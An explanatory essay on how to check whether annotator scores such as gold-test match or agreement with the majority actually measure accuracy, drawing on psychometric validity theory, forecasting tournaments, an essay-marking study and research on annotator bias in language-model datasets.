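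In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how researchers could validate a test when no observation fully captures the quality it is meant to measure. They suggested checking whether the score correlates with other tests of that quality, and whether groups that ought to score differently do so. Samuel Messick later argued that all such evidence contributes to a single judgement about what a score means. Michael Kane writes out that judgement as a chain of claims and tests each one. The table applies his steps to a gold test with a cut-off of 90 percent.

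| Step | Claim | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The gold labels are correct | People with the relevant knowledge review them |
| Generalisation | Similar gold items would give similar scores | Estimate the test's reliability |
| Extrapolation | People who do well on gold items do well on ordinary comments | Compare gold scores with verified accuracy on ordinary comments |
| Decision | Removing people who score below 90 percent improves the data | Compare the final labels with and without them |

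A long gold test with perfect labels and no coded comments would pass the first two checks but could fail the third.

### Finding independent answers

To check the third claim, the client needs a criterion, meaning a set of items whose true labels come from something other than annotators' opinions. Kurvers and colleagues, for example, used medical data with such labels. A mammogram counted as showing cancer if the woman was diagnosed within 12 months, and as clear if she remained free of cancer for two years. For the skin lesions, a panel examined tissue samples. The panel still used human judgement, but it had evidence that dermatologists looking at photographs did not, so the two groups were less likely to make the same mistakes.

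Comments rarely come with this kind of follow-up. A client could use cases where the writer later explained what they meant, or pay people who know the code to write abusive comments and harmless ones that look similar. The client would know the true labels of these invented comments, just as researchers knew which errors they had planted in greenhouse gas figures. Invented comments may be easier or odder than real ones, so it would be safer to include both kinds.

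The criterion also has to include items that most people get wrong. If the majority is right on every item, each annotator's accuracy equals their agreement with the majority, and the correlation is exactly 1. That correlation would not show whether majority agreement measures accuracy on coded comments, even though it would look like excellent evidence for the score.

Coded comments may need to be more common in the criterion than in ordinary work, so that there are enough of them to measure accuracy on. If they make up half of the criterion but 20 percent of ordinary comments, the client can calculate accuracy separately for coded and plain comments, then weight the results at 20 and 80 percent. The client should select hard items by type, because selecting items on which annotators disagreed with the gold label would also bring in many items whose gold labels are wrong.

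### Comparing proxies with real outcomes

Forecasting suits this kind of study because events eventually show how accurate the forecasts were. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, analysed 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament for forecasting world events. They randomly divided each person's questions into two sets, then tested how well various scores from one set predicted accuracy on the other.

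| Score | Correlation with accuracy on the other set | Correlation with the same score on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the consensus | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Making small changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Self-rated expertise was almost perfectly reliable but unrelated to accuracy. Closeness to the consensus predicted accuracy on new questions nearly as well as past accuracy did. This is strong evidence for scoring people by agreement when the crowd is well informed. However, Kurvers and colleagues also used data from this tournament, so their forecasting result and this one aren't independent.

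Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a smaller study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. Closeness to the consensus correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions but at only 0.44 with accuracy on different ones. It was also slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than the strongest ones.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Luck weakens correlations. If a gold test has few items, its scores will correlate only weakly with verified accuracy, even if both measure exactly the same quality. The standard correction is

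underlying correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose scores on the earlier 20-item gold test, which has a reliability of 0.29, correlate at 0.40 with accuracy on a longer criterion test, which has a reliability of 0.80. The underlying correlation is 0.40 / √(0.29 × 0.80), or about 0.83. At these reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same quality would be expected to correlate at only 0.48, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a score is invalid.

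The correction doesn't make the 20-item test better at choosing annotators, because the client still has only the unreliable scores. If the client lengthened the gold test until its reliability was also 0.80, the expected correlation would rise from 0.40 to about 0.66.

A small study also leaves the corrected figure very uncertain. With 50 annotators, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.61. Dividing both ends by 0.48 gives a range from 0.28 to more than 1, the maximum possible correlation.

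The formula assumes that luck affects the two scores independently, so they should come from different items. For the forecasters, the correlation between closeness to the consensus and accuracy on different questions was 0.60, which corrects to 0.60 / √(0.81 × 0.74), or about 0.77. On the same questions, the correlation was 0.69, which would correct to 0.89. The higher figure is misleading because a lucky or unlucky forecast affects both scores at once.

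A study that validates a gold test needs to include annotators who failed it. A client who studies only those who passed may wrongly conclude that the test is useless. Similarly, Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140 would probably find a low correlation between IQ and accuracy.

### Two qualities, two methods

A high correlation between gold match and verified accuracy could still partly reflect conformity. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table to check for this kind of confusion. Researchers measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

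In a hypothetical example, a client measures accuracy and conformity in two formats. In the first, annotators label single comments. Gold match is meant to measure their accuracy, and agreement with the majority measures their conformity. In the second, they choose the more harmful of two comments. Accuracy is how often they choose the one that independent evidence shows to be more harmful, and conformity is how often they choose the same one as most other people. Both formats include coded comments, and each of the four scores uses different items.

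| Scores compared (constructed) | If gold match measures accuracy | If gold match measures conformity |
|---|---|---|
| **Same quality, different formats** | | |
| Gold match and verified accuracy on pairs | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Majority agreement on labels and on pairs | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Different qualities, same format** | | |
| Gold match and majority agreement on labels | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Verified accuracy and majority agreement on pairs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
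| **Different qualities, different formats** | | |
| Gold match and majority agreement on pairs | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Majority agreement on labels and verified accuracy on pairs | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the middle column, gold match correlates most strongly with verified accuracy, although the format is different. In the last column, it correlates much more strongly with majority agreement in both formats than with verified accuracy. This could happen if neither the client's expert nor most annotators knew the code. Unreliability can't explain the low correlation of 0.20, because a gold score that was mostly luck would not have a correlation of 0.75 with a score from different items.

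If the majority is usually right, accurate annotators will usually agree with it, so some correlation between accuracy and conformity is no cause for concern. The client should worry if gold match correlates more strongly with conformity than with accuracy.

A small team can't be confident in a table like this. With 40 annotators, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.12 to 0.48 for a correlation of 0.20 and about 0.35 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.60, so the two overlap. With 150 annotators, they would be clearly separate.

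### Agreement, errors and accuracy in essay marking

*Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (Wind, 2012) compared several ways of judging raters. Twenty trained raters each scored the same 365 student essays from Georgia from 1 to 4 on organisation, style, conventions and sentence formation. A committee of six to eight experts also scored the essays. A rater's score counted as accurate if it was identical to the committee's, as about 68 percent were.

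Raters' severity had no significant correlation with their accuracy. Outfit, the statistic that rises when a rater gives surprising marks, had a correlation of −0.74 with accuracy, so more erratic raters tended to be less accurate. With only 20 raters, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to −0.89. The result suggests that fit statistics can help identify inaccurate raters when a trained team shares the experts' standard. It doesn't apply to a case like Ben's, where the surprising labels are the correct ones.

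Wind also measures "accuracy agreement", which is how often two raters are either both right or both wrong. Wind reports a correlation of 0.94 between this and agreement, and concludes that agreement gives similar information to accuracy. But raters who give the same mark are always both right or both wrong, so every agreement also counts as accuracy agreement. On average, raters gave the same mark 58 percent of the time, and accuracy agreement was only about two percentage points higher, so the two measures are almost the same. Rater 19 had the highest accuracy agreement of the 20 raters but was the least accurate when measured directly against the committee.

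The thesis lists a lower accuracy agreement than rating agreement for several raters, which should be impossible, so it may list some numbers against the wrong raters. Matching the published figures by rater number gives correlations of about 0.03 instead of 0.94, and −0.34 instead of −0.74. The study is only weak evidence that outfit correlates with accuracy, and it doesn't show that agreement does.

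The committee's marks are also an uncertain standard. Wind treats them as consistent and doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, but acknowledges that tiredness or group dynamics may have affected their marks. The accuracy measure's reported reliability of 0.97 takes the committee's marks as given, so it doesn't show that the raters would rank in the same order if they were scored against a second committee's marks.

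If the experts' marks were noisy, the true relationship between outfit and accuracy could be stronger than the one reported. But if the experts and raters shared mistaken habits, the accuracy measure would partly reflect conformity to the experts. Knowing how often the experts agreed with each other would help assess the noise, but not the shared mistakes.

### Whether a score works equally well for different groups

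A score can be valid for most annotators and unfair to some. One way to check is to compare people from different groups who have the same overall score and see whether one group does worse on a particular item. Testing researchers call such a difference differential item functioning. For example, speakers of a dialect might do worse on a gold item labeled "harmful" because it contains a word that is an insult in standard English but affectionate in their dialect.

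| Score on the other gold items (constructed) | Dialect speakers who choose the gold label | Other annotators who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 70% |
| Middle | 53% | 80% |
| High | 72% | 90% |

At every level, the other annotators have about 3.5 times the dialect speakers' odds of choosing the gold label. This shows that the item works differently for the two groups, but it doesn't show which group is right. The dialect speakers may have understood the comment better than the expert who set the gold label.

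This check can't find a bias that runs through the whole gold test. If every item penalised dialect speakers equally, their total scores would fall too, and each item would look fair when the client compared people with the same total. The client needs the independent criterion to detect such a bias. Suppose that, among people with a gold score of 80 percent, dialect speakers average 88 percent on the criterion and others average 80. The gold test then underrates dialect speakers, and a client using a single cut-off would reject some who are more accurate than people it accepts.

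An unreliable gold test can also make fair scoring look biased. Suppose two groups have average true accuracies of 80 and 85 percent, and the test is equally fair to both but has a reliability of 0.29. Among people with the same gold score, members of the second group will still be about 3.5 points more accurate on average, because high scores in the first group are more often due to good luck and low scores in the second are more often due to bad luck. So the client should use a longer test before concluding that a score is biased.

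The number of annotators also affects how small a gap the test can detect. If criterion scores among people with the same gold score have a standard deviation of 6 points, comparing 50 people from each group gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference. A gap of eight points would be easy to detect, but a gap of two could be due to chance.

A client can also check whether an annotator is equally accurate on different kinds of material. Wind describes a 2007 study by George Engelhard, which found that some raters' accuracy in scoring essays depended on whether the student was a boy or a girl. An annotator could similarly have a good overall score but often misjudge comments in one dialect.

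### Whether the score depends on who wrote the item

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, checked the discriminant validity of AI models' scores on three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote sentences or questions. A model's score is meant to measure how well it understands language, but it could also reflect familiarity with the writers.

In one experiment, researchers trained BERT, a language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, its F1 scores for these writers were between 0.76 and 0.91. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it reached an F1 score of 0.8 for a writer who had produced 24 percent of the examples. Its scores were below 0.5 on MNLI, a much larger dataset for natural language inference.

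Telling the model who wrote each example also raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. The increase on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, was not statistically significant.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from writers whose work was not in the training data. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, average accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

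Lower accuracy could mean that the new writers' questions were harder. To check, the researchers moved 10 to 30 percent of one writer's examples into the training data, keeping its total size the same. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the most productive writers. The questions were therefore not too hard for the model, which had benefited from learning the writer's habits. The change on MNLI was small, which suggests that differences in accuracy there came mostly from how hard the examples were.

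The researchers recommend that different people write the training and test examples. Similarly, if a client's gold items all come from one expert, it would help to add equally hard items from a second. If annotators trained by the first expert do much better on that expert's items, their scores partly reflect familiarity with that expert. But this experiment tested models on text that people wrote freely, so it doesn't show how much annotators learn about an expert from labels such as "harmful".

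### When there is no independent truth

Without outside evidence, a client can't tell whether most annotators agree because they know the answer or because they make the same mistake, but can still identify some labels as wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that someone who labels a photo of a tree as a strawberry is wrong, even if nobody knows the tree's species. Counting such impossible labels gives a minimum error rate, though an annotator who makes no obvious mistakes may still make many subtle ones.

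The client could also change something that should affect the score and see whether it does. For example, it could ask a random half of annotators to work twice as fast, which should lower any score that measures care. This test is an experimental version of Cronbach and Meehl's suggestion to compare groups that ought to differ, and it doesn't require a correct label for any item.

The same approach can test a score as a measure of knowledge, if the client trusts the person who teaches that knowledge. In the large constructed crowd where 20 percent of comments were coded, a typical annotator was 76 percent accurate and agreed with the majority on 88 percent of comments. If the client teaches the code to a few randomly chosen annotators, and they then label 90 percent of coded comments correctly, as they do plain ones, their accuracy rises to 90 percent but their agreement with the majority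 falls to 74 percent. Agreement with the majority does not measure accuracy on this task, because it falls when annotators learn something relevant and true.

Questions of taste may have no answer that is right for everyone, but the client can still test whether a score measures care. If it does, people who score well should be more likely to stand by their choices when they review them later without seeing what others chose. As with self-consistency, someone who always picks the longer answer would pass this test, so the client would need other evidence too.

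In some tasks, the true outcome is known but is a noisy measure of skill. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance will look wrong whenever the event doesn't happen. In a simulation, *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found conditions under which a crowd's combined forecast was a more reliable standard than the outcomes. A client who asks annotators to predict uncertain events, such as whether a threat will lead to violence, may therefore have good reason to score them against the crowd as well as the outcomes. This argument doesn't apply to coded comments, where the true label isn't a matter of chance and the crowd's errors don't cancel out.
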